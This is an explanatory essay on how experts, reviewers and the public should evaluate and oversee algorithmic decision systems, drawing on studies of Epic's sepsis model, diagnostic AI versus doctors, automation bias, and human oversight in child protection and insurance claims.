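The 2021 study drew on both medical and technical training. Its 12 authors included three people with medical degrees, two nurses, an engineer and someone with a master's degree in economics. Singh worked in both internal medicine and a department that studies health data. Doctors' knowledge was essential, because a modeller could easily treat a billing code as a fact about the patient. But doctors at hundreds of hospitals could not learn the error rates just by seeing the alerts, because the model produces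 no alert when it misses someone.

The case therefore counts against leaving the judgement either to the people who built the model or to people who only use it. The researchers needed some members who understood sepsis, others who understood statistics, and at least a few who understood enough of both to see that the definition was the problem. They also needed the hospital's own scores and patient records, which let Michigan test the model without seeing how it worked, since Epic kept it proprietary.

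### What changed after the study

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. The new version also did much better than the original when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had reacted. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent ones.

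Most alerts are still false. When Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The required threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of cases if it had used Emory's setting. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. This excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test, so the figures above don't cover some of the patients who became ill fastest.

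A study can also fairly evaluate alerts by patient or by score, and a patient may get dozens of scores per stay. Counting by patient treats one high score before sepsis begins as a success, however many scores were wrong, so counting every score comes closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* applies both methods to the new version and reports an AUC of 0.86 by patient but 0.62 by score, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch might reasonably use the figures by patient, but one that plans to page a nurse for every alert should use the figures by score. A statistician can calculate both, but needs to ask the nurses what they will do with the alerts to know which figures to use.

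In August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. By then the Michigan results had been public for four years. Some of these organisations may have found that it worked better on their own patients, as it did at some of the four sites, and others may never have checked. These accuracy studies also don't show whether the new alerts save lives, because Wong and colleagues didn't set out to measure that.

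### Knowing enough to question a specialist

A hospital can't expect every doctor on its buying committee to be able to run such a study, but it needs people who can tell a good study from a bad one and ask the vendor awkward questions. These people need what the sociologists Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. They distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. By language they mean much more than vocabulary, including the unwritten sense of which objections are serious, which people in a field pick up by talking to each other.

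The idea grew partly out of Harry Collins's own experience. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and by the end of the decade he could join their technical discussions despite not being a physicist. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, about whether the team understood the noise in a 40-metre prototype well enough to build detectors 4 kilometres long. He used a dissenting LIGO scientist's arguments. Barish replied that the prototype was already quiet enough and that making it a hundred times longer would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins couldn't have built either machine, but he understood the reply and saw that it might settle the matter.

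Collins and Evans propose that, in principle, someone who has learned only the language of a field could become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call this a bold conjecture and tried to refute it with imitation games, in which a judge questions hidden participants and tries to identify who has the real experience. They expected blind people to reveal gaps in their understanding of sight and were surprised when this didn't happen. The result is weaker evidence about hospital committees than it may seem, because blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about what they see, while a ward manager may have had only an afternoon's presentation from a vendor.

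The concept therefore supports the idea that domain experts can judge software, but they would need long and regular contact with people who test models. Collins and Evans think the fluency fades or becomes distorted without that contact. They also warn against using the term to justify someone joining technical debates without first establishing that the person has the expertise. Even a fluent administrator might not have persuaded the judges in the Texas school-test case, who gave more weight to specialists in measurement.

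For the sepsis model, a fluent doctor would ask at least the following:

- What did you count as sepsis, and when did it start?
- Did you include scores from after treatment had begun?
- How many alerts will my nurses get for each patient they can help?
- Which patients did you leave out?
- Has anyone outside the company tested it on patients like ours?

Anyone can read these questions from a list, but it takes more knowledge to notice an evasive answer, such as an AUC calculated per patient in reply to the question about alerts. Six months on a ward would help a data scientist in a similar way, and might have led a modeller to distrust the billing codes.

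### Asking people what they already know

Most people affected by automated decisions don't have time to learn the language of a field. An alternative is to ask them questions that don't require it. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (Kahn and Kohli, 2024) compares this with designing an aeroplane, where engineers should decide how strong the wings are and passengers can say whether the seats are comfortable.

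The researchers learned this from their own mistake in Togo, where the government used machine learning on mobile phone records to decide who would get cash payments during the Covid-19 pandemic. They asked people in rural villages which uses of phone data they would support or forbid, and often got blank stares. When they then used pictures and stories to explain what the records contain, and asked how people would feel if a spouse, the village or the government could see theirs, people had a lot to say. The villagers were concerned about what their families and neighbours might find out, whereas privacy specialists had worried about surveillance, consent and whether someone could identify a person from anonymous records.

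The first interviews could have left the impression that villagers had nothing to contribute about phone data. The second set took more technical work, because someone had to understand the records well enough to explain them to people with little schooling. Involving people without technical training can therefore increase the need for technical staff, at least those who can explain the data.

### How developers use experts

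Developers often consult domain experts, but rarely about what to predict. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 publications about building machine-learning systems whose titles used terms such as "domain expert" or "non-expert". Of these, 51 gave no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert. In one case, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Publications that did give a reason usually cited a qualification or a job.

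The reviewers also recorded when the experts took part. Some experts contributed to more than one stage:

| Stage | Times experts took part |
|---|---|
| Collecting or labelling data | 44 |
| Evaluating the system with users | 26 |
| Building a store of knowledge for it | 20 |
| Designing the algorithm | 15 |
| Testing its accuracy | 15 |
| Deciding what to predict and how to use it | 4 |

Doctors in these projects were much more likely to label scans than to discuss whether a hospital needed software to read them. A doctor who labels data under someone else's definition of sepsis can't correct that definition. The reviewers describe this as treating experts like textbooks, because developers extract facts from them but give them little influence over the goals.

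The figures are only a rough guide to current practice. Díaz and Smith searched titles, so they missed projects in which a doctor helped from the start but the title didn't include "expert". Some of the publications date from the 1990s, and authors may not have mentioned every conversation they had with experts. The vagueness about who counts as an expert is easier to establish because it is in the texts themselves. It matters to buyers because "validated by experts" could mean 20 senior nurses or one student.

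Qualifications also don't guarantee the right knowledge. In a project the reviewers cite, graduate students in social work and members of the local community labelled Twitter posts that might predict violence between gangs. The community members noticed details that the students missed, even though they had helped to train the students.

### Tests written by domain experts

Domain experts can also shape a system by writing the test it has to pass. For example, 262 doctors who between them had practised in 60 countries helped write OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and criteria for judging a model's replies. The doctors had to say what a good answer would include and what would make an answer dangerous, which didn't require them to build a model or know how one works.

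Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and another language model checks which ones a reply meets. The score for a reply is

score = points for the criteria it meets / total of all the positive points available

Suppose someone describes chest pain that spreads to the left arm. A doctor scoring the system's reply might give 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and −8 for suggesting an antacid first. A reply that recommends the ambulance and asks nothing gets 10 out of 15, or 67%. If it also suggests the antacid first, it gets 2 out of 15, or 13%. The doctor's numbers express a value judgement about how bad the antacid advice is, which other doctors can dispute and engineers can use to score the system.

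This gives doctors a say in what counts as good, which few of the experts in the 112 publications had. But OpenAI commissioned the test, recruited the doctors and decided how to use the results. The test also measures written replies, so a model could score well without helping patients who ignore its advice or describe their symptoms badly. Technical experts are still needed to check whether the marks given by the grading model match doctors' marks, and whether developers have trained their product on the test.

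A hospital or welfare office could use the same method on a much smaller scale. Caseworkers at Dana Reyes's office could have written 100 invented applications before the office bought a model, including several with back pay, and said what should happen to each. That would probably have exposed the fault that led to the first decision against her. The office couldn't have used the results to estimate how often the model is wrong overall, because difficult cases that caseworkers invent aren't a fair sample of the 10,000 applications it receives each month.

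### How much technical knowledge is enough

Checking whether software does what its designers specified requires someone with full technical training and access to the code, and the supplier's employees shouldn't be the only people who do it. The people who use the system don't need this training, but they should supply test cases with known answers. If the rules are as simple as Robodebt's, users can do most of the checking themselves.

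To check whether a score predicts what its makers claim, an organisation needs a statistician, or someone with equivalent skill, working with a person who knows how the records were produced. One pair can serve a whole hospital or several small ones, provided they test the system separately on each hospital's patients. They need the scores and later outcomes, and must be independent of the seller. A hospital without these people can hire them, but adding more doctors to the committee won't replace them.

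Deciding whether to act on the score requires the least technical knowledge, but more people need that knowledge. Everyone with a vote should understand how many cases the system misses and how many of its alerts are false. Most people can learn this in a few minutes if someone presents it as a count of patients. Learning to choose between fairness measures that can't all hold at once takes longer, perhaps a morning with worked examples. If the people deciding still can't follow the choice, the technical staff may need to explain it better before anyone concludes that the staff should make it.

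## Do professionals decide better than AI systems, and can they correct them?

When Dana Reyes applied for help with her rent, the model and the first caseworker both got her case wrong. A second official, who had her payslips, got it right. Studies mostly find that professionals don't judge cases better than software does, and the evidence is mixed on whether they notice when the software is wrong. People who want professionals to decide individual cases often assume that most professionals do both, like the second official.

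### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with a formula at predicting outcomes such as who would succeed in training, break parole or recover from a mental illness. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how the researchers counted, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. Many of the rest were close to ties, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that formulas beat experts, but a formula that ties with an expert still has an advantage if it costs less.

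The experts often had more information than the formula, but the extra information didn't always help them. They did worse relative to the formula when they had interviewed the person.

One reason is that experts are inconsistent. Suppose an expert's judgements follow a rule, perhaps one the expert couldn't put into words, plus random variation caused by tiredness or the previous case. If we measure accuracy by the correlation with the outcome (0 for no relationship, 1 for a perfect one), then

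expert's accuracy = rule's accuracy × √(share of the variation in judgements that comes from the rule)

If an expert's rule has an accuracy of 0.50 and accounts for 64% of the variation in the expert's judgements, the expert's accuracy is 0.50 × 0.8 (the square root of 0.64), or 0.40. A formula that copies the rule without the random variation has an accuracy of 0.50. Lewis Goldberg tested this in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), using 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality tests whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, and the formulas were usually slightly more accurate than the psychologists they copied.

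How much weight a formula gives each fact often matters little. Robyn Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* that formulas can do better than experts even when every fact counts equally. Someone still has to choose the relevant facts and know whether each should raise or lower the score, which experts are good at. So although this research counts against having experts judge single cases, it supports having them help design formulas.

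Meehl also described when to ignore a formula. Suppose it predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should predict that he'll stay at home. Reyes's back pay was the same kind of decisive fact. But experts who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many, because many facts only seem decisive.

To compare predictions, researchers also need a recorded outcome. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that researchers studying the superiority of formulas typically assume this outcome fully captures the decision's purpose. A formula could predict recorded overpayments better than Reyes's caseworker and still be worse at finding people who aren't entitled to the money.

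### Doctors against AI at diagnosis

In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, an AI system called MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

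An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how the test works. The AI or the doctor starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file answers, and invents plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ordered. Another language model grades the final diagnosis against the published one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. MAI-DxO runs a single language model in five roles: ranking the most likely diseases, choosing tests, arguing against the leading theory, objecting to wasteful spending and checking the work for consistency.

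The doctors in that earlier version were 21 generalists who had to work without any reference material. They averaged 20% accuracy, with the best reaching 41%, and spent about 12 minutes on each case. The published study let doctors look things up, which made the comparison fairer and narrowed the gap, but the AI was still more than twice as accurate.

Microsoft's test compared the AI with individual physicians, but a hospital would call in specialists for a baffling patient. The test involved no treatment, so the scores don't show whether patients would do better. The journal also chooses cases because they are hard and instructive, so a system that suspects rare diseases too readily may lose few points for it. The emergency cases partly reduce this last concern, because they were more ordinary and the AI still led by 33 points.

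In April 2026 a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported on a test of an OpenAI reasoning model that used the records of real emergency patients. They graded the model's diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival in the emergency room and admission to the hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called the paper excellent but objected to the claim that the model had outdone doctors in emergency room decisions. He said it had given second opinions on paper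 and hadn't managed any patients in real time.

HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors need that list early in their reasoning, when they have to decide what to rule out first.

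Even so, general doctors working alone are now clearly worse than the best AI systems at diagnosing disease from written information. Microsoft and Beth Israel plan to test MAI-DxO on people in the emergency department's waiting room, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently.

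### AI and radiologists in Sweden

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening provides stronger evidence about actual care, because it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results. Two radiologists read each woman's images in the group screened without AI. In the other group, software first gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10, then two radiologists read those with the highest score and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

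In the trial, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, without raising more false alarms. The remaining cancers, which were found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. An earlier report on the trial found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial hasn't shown that fewer women die. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The trial also tested only one product in one country's screening programme, where the radiologists were used to reading large numbers of images. Radiologists decided whom to recall in both groups, so the trial didn't compare their decisions with decisions made by AI alone. The software mainly helped by directing their attention, assigning a second reading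 to the images that most needed one.

### Questions without a correct answer

All these studies could count right answers because a patient either has a disease or doesn't, and a biopsy or the passage of time usually shows which. Rationing decisions can't be checked this way. Suppose a hospital has one place left in a care-management programme. The programme would prevent two hospital stays over the next year for one patient, but only one for another patient who is much sicker. A better model could make both forecasts more reliable, but staff who fully accepted them could still disagree about who should get the place. To measure an AI's accuracy on this question, someone would first have to decide what the right answer was, and the score would then show how often the AI agreed with whoever decided.

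Medical training doesn't supply a right answer either, though it helps to know what a hospital stay does to a frail patient.

Many decisions involve both kinds of question. An insurer reviewing a request for a spinal injection has to predict whether the injection is likely to reduce the patient's pain, and someone could check that prediction. It also has to decide how much pain relief justifies the price, which isn't a prediction anyone could check. If the insurer defends its refusals by citing an AI's accuracy at diagnosis, that evidence is relevant only to the prediction.

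### When adding a person makes the result worse

One compromise is to let the AI advise and a professional decide, in the hope that each will catch the other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination outperformed both when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed signs of a gain.

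People working with AI did outperform people working without it. A hospital that would otherwise have to rely on unaided doctors can therefore expect to gain from giving them an AI adviser, even if the AI would do better alone.

Some arithmetic shows why a competent reviewer can lower accuracy. Suppose a system answers yes or no and is right a share a of the time. A reviewer overrules a share h of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Accuracy after the review is

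a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × h

This is higher than a only if (1 − a) × h is greater than a × f, or

h / f > a / (1 − a)

Take a reviewer who overrules 40% of the wrong answers and only 5% of the right ones, a ratio of 8. For every 1,000 cases:

| System's accuracy alone | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 78.5% |
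| 90% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 89.5% |
| 98% | 8 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 93.9% |

A reviewer who greatly improves a weak system can damage a strong one. If a system is right 98% of the time, reviewers improve its accuracy only if they are more than 49 times as likely to overrule an error as a correct answer. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has become much better since, so reviewers who helped in those studies might do harm today if they have no more information than the AI.

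The condition changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose clinicians review only refusals, as the rules of Medicare's WISeR pilot require, and that 90% of the refusals are right. If wrongly refusing care is three times as bad as wrongly paying for it, the required ratio falls from 9 to 3, and the reviewer with a ratio of 8 is worth having. A legislature can therefore sensibly require human review of refusals even if the review makes decisions slightly less accurate overall.

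The quality of decisions also depends on how people and AI work together. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) let half of a group of 50 doctors consult GPT-4 as they liked while working through written cases. These doctors scored 76%, barely better than the 74% of those who used ordinary references, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%.

The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a later trial of more structured teamwork, in which 70 US physicians worked with an AI that analysed the case either before or after they gave their own view. The AI then summarised where the two views agreed and disagreed, criticised both and invited discussion. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary references. The AI alone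 scored 90%. The trial was too small to show that the AI really outperformed the teams, so better teamwork may have closed most of the gap between them, but nothing suggests that the doctors added to what the AI could do alone.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Reviewers can accept too much or too little of a system's advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that radiologists can accept too much. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell further among the least experienced, from 80% to 20%.

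This is consistent with the Swedish trial, because a radiologist who follows advice too readily still does well if the advice is good, and the Swedish software was good enough. But it means the radiologists there would be a weak safeguard if the software began to fail.

*Beyond End Predictions*, by Buçinca, Chouldechova and colleagues, cites experiments in which having software explain its advice, a seemingly obvious remedy, made people rely on wrong advice even more, apparently because an explanation makes a system look competent. The paper suggests that software should often give people relevant information instead of a verdict. For Dana Reyes, that might mean a note that her wages had doubled in one month and that nobody had checked why. That note gives a caseworker a reason to ask for a payslip rather than refuse her because of a high-risk warning.

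Buçinca and colleagues also warn that people may lose skills they stop using. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else, such as a change in the mix of patients, may explain the drop. If the loss of skill is real, it undermines the plan to keep doctors as a backup, because they would get worse at doing the job themselves the longer they relied on AI.

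Professionals can also make mistakes by ignoring good advice from an AI system. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although both had looked at the same X-ray and were likely to make some of the same mistakes. Access to the AI didn't consistently improve their diagnoses, but access to the patient's clinical history did. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to both.

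### Laws that rely on a reviewer

Many laws nevertheless treat a human reviewer as the main protection against a bad system. In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Green and Kak (2021) point out the irony that people now have to oversee algorithms that organisations adopted to make up for human shortcomings. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require. It also argues that the policies make matters worse, because they let a government defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who supervises it, and that person gets the blame for errors that began with the design.

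Human review can be a formality, as it was in the bulk denials at the insurer Cigna. ProPublica found that a Cigna system called PxDx checked whether the test or procedure on each claim was one the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said doctors signed off on 50 at a time.

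Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it sped up payment, and that it couldn't block care because patients had already been treated. These points may all be true, but patients could still end up with the bill. The automation was so basic that testing the software for AI errors would not have found the problem. A doctor signed every denial, so the process would have technically complied with a rule that forbids software to deny claims on its own.

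Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits its purpose and that the proposed oversight works. This seems reasonable, since the experiments above show that testing a reviewer is almost as easy as testing a model.

### Call screeners who caught the errors

The best evidence that professionals can correct a system comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child who may be at risk, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family. Since 2016, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored each referral from 1 to 20 to help screeners decide. For some of the highest scores, the default was to investigate, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to.

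For a time, a technical fault fed the model some wrong inputs, so the screeners unknowingly saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been. Screeners had departed from the tool's recommendation more often when the score was wrong than when it was right (h was greater than f, in the terms used above), even when doing so required a supervisor's approval. The tool had changed the screeners' behaviour overall, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

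The finding is valuable because it comes from real decisions and the fault was accidental, not designed to be easy to spot. But the screeners didn't catch every error, and being more likely to overrule wrong scores than correct ones raises accuracy only if the ratio is high enough. Unlike Cigna's doctors, the screeners also had the caller's account of what was happening to the child and could look up the family's records themselves.

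A later study of the same tool, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), found that the screeners also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. If the county had followed the tool alone, it would have investigated a share of referrals 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners deciding, the gap was 9 points. The evidence on whether the screeners' decisions were more accurate than the tool's was mixed, and depended partly on which outcome the researchers counted.

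All research on child protection faces this difficulty. De-Arteaga and Jeanselme's team explain that the tool predicts whether a court will remove a child from home, because that is on record, while the screener wants to know whether the child is at risk. Many children at risk need a visit and some help but never go into foster care. The researchers found cases that screeners treated as high-risk but that models trained to predict removal rated low. They propose training a model on screeners' decisions where different screeners would consistently agree, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. This method assumes that consistent experts are right, and the researchers warn that the experts may instead share a prejudice.

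High overall accuracy can mislead here too, as it did with the police model for predicting crashes. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) studied families at an agency in the US Midwest that tries to reunite children with their parents. A model trained on a common questionnaire about parenting attitudes predicted the outcome correctly for 86.4% of families. But most families were reunited, and the model identified only 16.7% of those that weren't. A model trained on the topics in caseworkers' notes identified 35.7% of them, which is better but still poor. The study had questionnaires from only 145 families, so neither figure is precise.

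Moon and colleagues also cite field studies in which caseworkers used their discretion to counter scores they thought were racially biased, tried to guess what raised a score, or gamed the model to get the score they wanted. Gaming a model may help a particular family, but it hides the caseworker's disagreement from the model's developers. If the caseworker recorded an override instead, the developers would know where to look for a fault.

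### What a reviewer needs

The difference between Allegheny's screeners and Cigna's doctors probably has little to do with talent. Their working conditions were almost opposite.

Time is the easiest condition to check. Nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, and an organisation that processes thousands of cases a day can work out how many minutes its staff have for each. If it doesn't have enough staff to review every case properly, a careful review of one refusal in ten, chosen at random, would reveal more about the system than signing off all of them without proper review. It wouldn't protect people whose refusals weren't selected.

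Reviewers also need information that the software didn't have. A caseworker who sees only the facts that went into Reyes's score has to combine the same facts as the model, a task at which experts have done worse than models since the 1950s. By telephoning her, the caseworker can learn about the back pay. Appeals have an advantage over routine review because the applicant usually brings new evidence. Reviewers also do better if they form a view before seeing the score, or don't see it at all, as with the staff who check requests for benefit advances in Britain.

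Reviewers have authority if they can change an outcome without a struggle. Allegheny's screeners overruled some scores even though they needed approval to do so, but others may have decided that a doubtful case wasn't worth the effort of seeking it. Ideally, reviewers should also be able to report faults that affect other people, such as an error in how the model treats back pay.

The last condition, that disagreeing carries no penalty, is harder to guarantee. Managers can set targets that discourage disagreement, as UnitedHealth's reportedly did for nH Predict. Even without targets, staff are more likely to be blamed for overruling the software than for following it. If a screener overrules a high score and the child is later hurt, the record shows that the screener ignored a warning. A screener who needlessly sends an investigator to a family because the score was high is much less likely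 to have to explain the decision. An organisation could reduce the pressure to agree by requiring reasons for following the software as well as for overruling it, at least in a random sample of cases.

The override rate alone doesn't show whether human review is working. If reviewers overrule 1% of decisions, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading the files. A low rate may help a court decide whether a company relies heavily on a score, as in the SCHUFA case, but it isn't evidence that the score is right. To test the reviewers, an office can add invented files with known errors to the queue, much as airports add images of fictitious weapons to luggage X-rays to test security staff. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch gives h, and the share of correct decisions they overturn gives f.

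### Where this leaves the claim about cases

Professionals have no general claim to the final say on each case when the outcome can be checked and independent tests show that a model predicts it better than they do. A hospital that let doctors freely overrule a very accurate diagnostic system could misdiagnose more patients. In such settings, professionals should overrule the system only when they have information it lacks, and they should be able to say what that information is.

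Professionals have a stronger claim to decide where the files leave out much of what matters, as in child protection, or where the model predicts a poor proxy. Their claim is also stronger when the system is new or conditions have changed, because nobody yet knows how accurate the system is. In rationing, better forecasts don't entitle AI to decide, and professionals who decide instead need a justification other than accuracy.

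These results don't show who should design the systems or decide whether to adopt them. A doctor who diagnoses less accurately than MAI-DxO may still know that a billing code is a bad definition of sepsis, and screeners who can't predict better than a model may be the first to see that removal from home is a bad measure of risk. A hospital could use a system that diagnoses better than any doctor to treat more people, while an insurer could use the same system to pay for fewer people's treatment.

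## Should professionals or the public have the last word?

A system's accuracy doesn't determine what it should be used for, so someone has to choose. Professionals, the public and the people who build the software each have a claim to make that choice, but each claim depends on a premise that holds for some decisions and not for others.

### Professional control

1. Whoever makes a decision about a person should know the field, owe that person a duty and face consequences for deciding badly.
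2. Licensed professionals meet all three conditions.
3. Software developers usually don't.
4. Therefore professionals, and not developers, should have the last word.

The third premise is mostly true. If a doctor's carelessness harms patients, a regulator can bar the doctor from practising. A developer whose model harms far more patients may lose their job, but usually doesn't need a licence to get another.

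The second premise covers fewer people than it seems to. Most benefit caseworkers have no licence to lose, and credit officers work for the lender. A licence may also do little in practice. Cigna's doctors were licensed, yet they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied. A regulator can act only if it learns of such conduct, and a patient can't tell from a denial letter how long the doctor spent on the claim.

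Even where all the premises hold, they support control only over decisions about one person. Suppose a hospital has 200 places in a care-management programme, and 20 doctors each have 30 patients who would benefit. A conscientious doctor argues for all 30, so together they ask for 600 places. Their duty to advocate for their own patients makes them poor judges between those patients and other doctors' patients. Medical knowledge can help to rank the patients, but it doesn't show how much sicker someone must be to go ahead of a patient who would benefit more, or whether the hospital should pay for another 400 places.

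Professionals also have their own interests. Under Original Medicare, clinics earn more when they provide more treatment, and English schools looked better in 2020 if their teachers graded generously. These interests are a reason not to let a profession set its own budget or decide alone whether software should check its work, though its members can still give advice.

In Boston Review (2024), the philosopher Lily Hu objects to idealised pictures of professionals. In a book she discusses, Josh Simons, a political theorist and British MP, imagines Allegheny County's child-protection tool displacing a caseworker who has empathy, knows the context and is interested in the history of racism in the welfare system. Real caseworkers may be tired, badly paid or prejudiced. Hu cites the scholar Dorothy Roberts, who calls American child protection "benevolent terror" and describes caseworkers who search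 homes alongside police and rarely have a warrant.

Allegheny's screeners did better than this, cutting the racial gap in investigations to less than half of what the tool alone would have produced. But that result comes from one office, and another might have the caseworkers Roberts describes. Hu also argues that an institution's aims and legal powers matter more than its workers' character. If a county removes children for bad reasons, giving kind caseworkers the last word on each family doesn't change those reasons.

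### Democratic control

1. A system that makes decisions about people has to pursue some objective, and people's interests in that objective conflict.
2. Neither technical nor professional knowledge shows whose interests should win.
3. When knowledge can't settle such a conflict, the people who live with the result should settle it as equals.
4. Therefore the public should decide what these systems aim at, and whether anyone should use them.

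In *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*, Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim (2020) argue for oversight of AI by "all members of society", not just its developers. They think some systems should not be used at all, however well engineers optimise them, so they want society to ask whether AI belongs in a field before anyone introduces it there. Asking afterwards is harder, because once a welfare office has bought a model to score applicants, retrained its staff and dropped its old procedure, going back is expensive. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) says that most schemes for public participation leave out the question of whether to use AI at all, and gives child protection as an example of a field where people should be able to ask it.

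The economist Maximilian Kasy defends the first premise in *The Means of Prediction* (2025). He defines AI as automated decision-making that maximises some measurable reward, so somebody has to choose the reward. In practice, the choice belongs to whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI requires. Kasy thinks that when AI does harm, it is usually because it achieves an objective that suits its owners and hurts other people, and only rarely because it fails to achieve its objective.

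Kasy argues that different methods give roughly the same predictions for a given problem, and that the social conflict is over what to predict and how to act on the predictions. If that is right, citizens don't need to understand the algorithm. Autor (2026), reviewing the book, adds that people can vote on who has right of way at a crosswalk without being automotive engineers.

Kasy also explains why individual consent can't replace a collective decision. *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* (2025), a shorter account of the argument, gives the example of a health insurer that learns to predict a disease from publicly available facts about people. The volunteers whose records it uses can have perfect privacy, because the insurer needs only the general pattern. It can then refuse cover to everyone who fits that pattern, whether or not they agreed to share their data.

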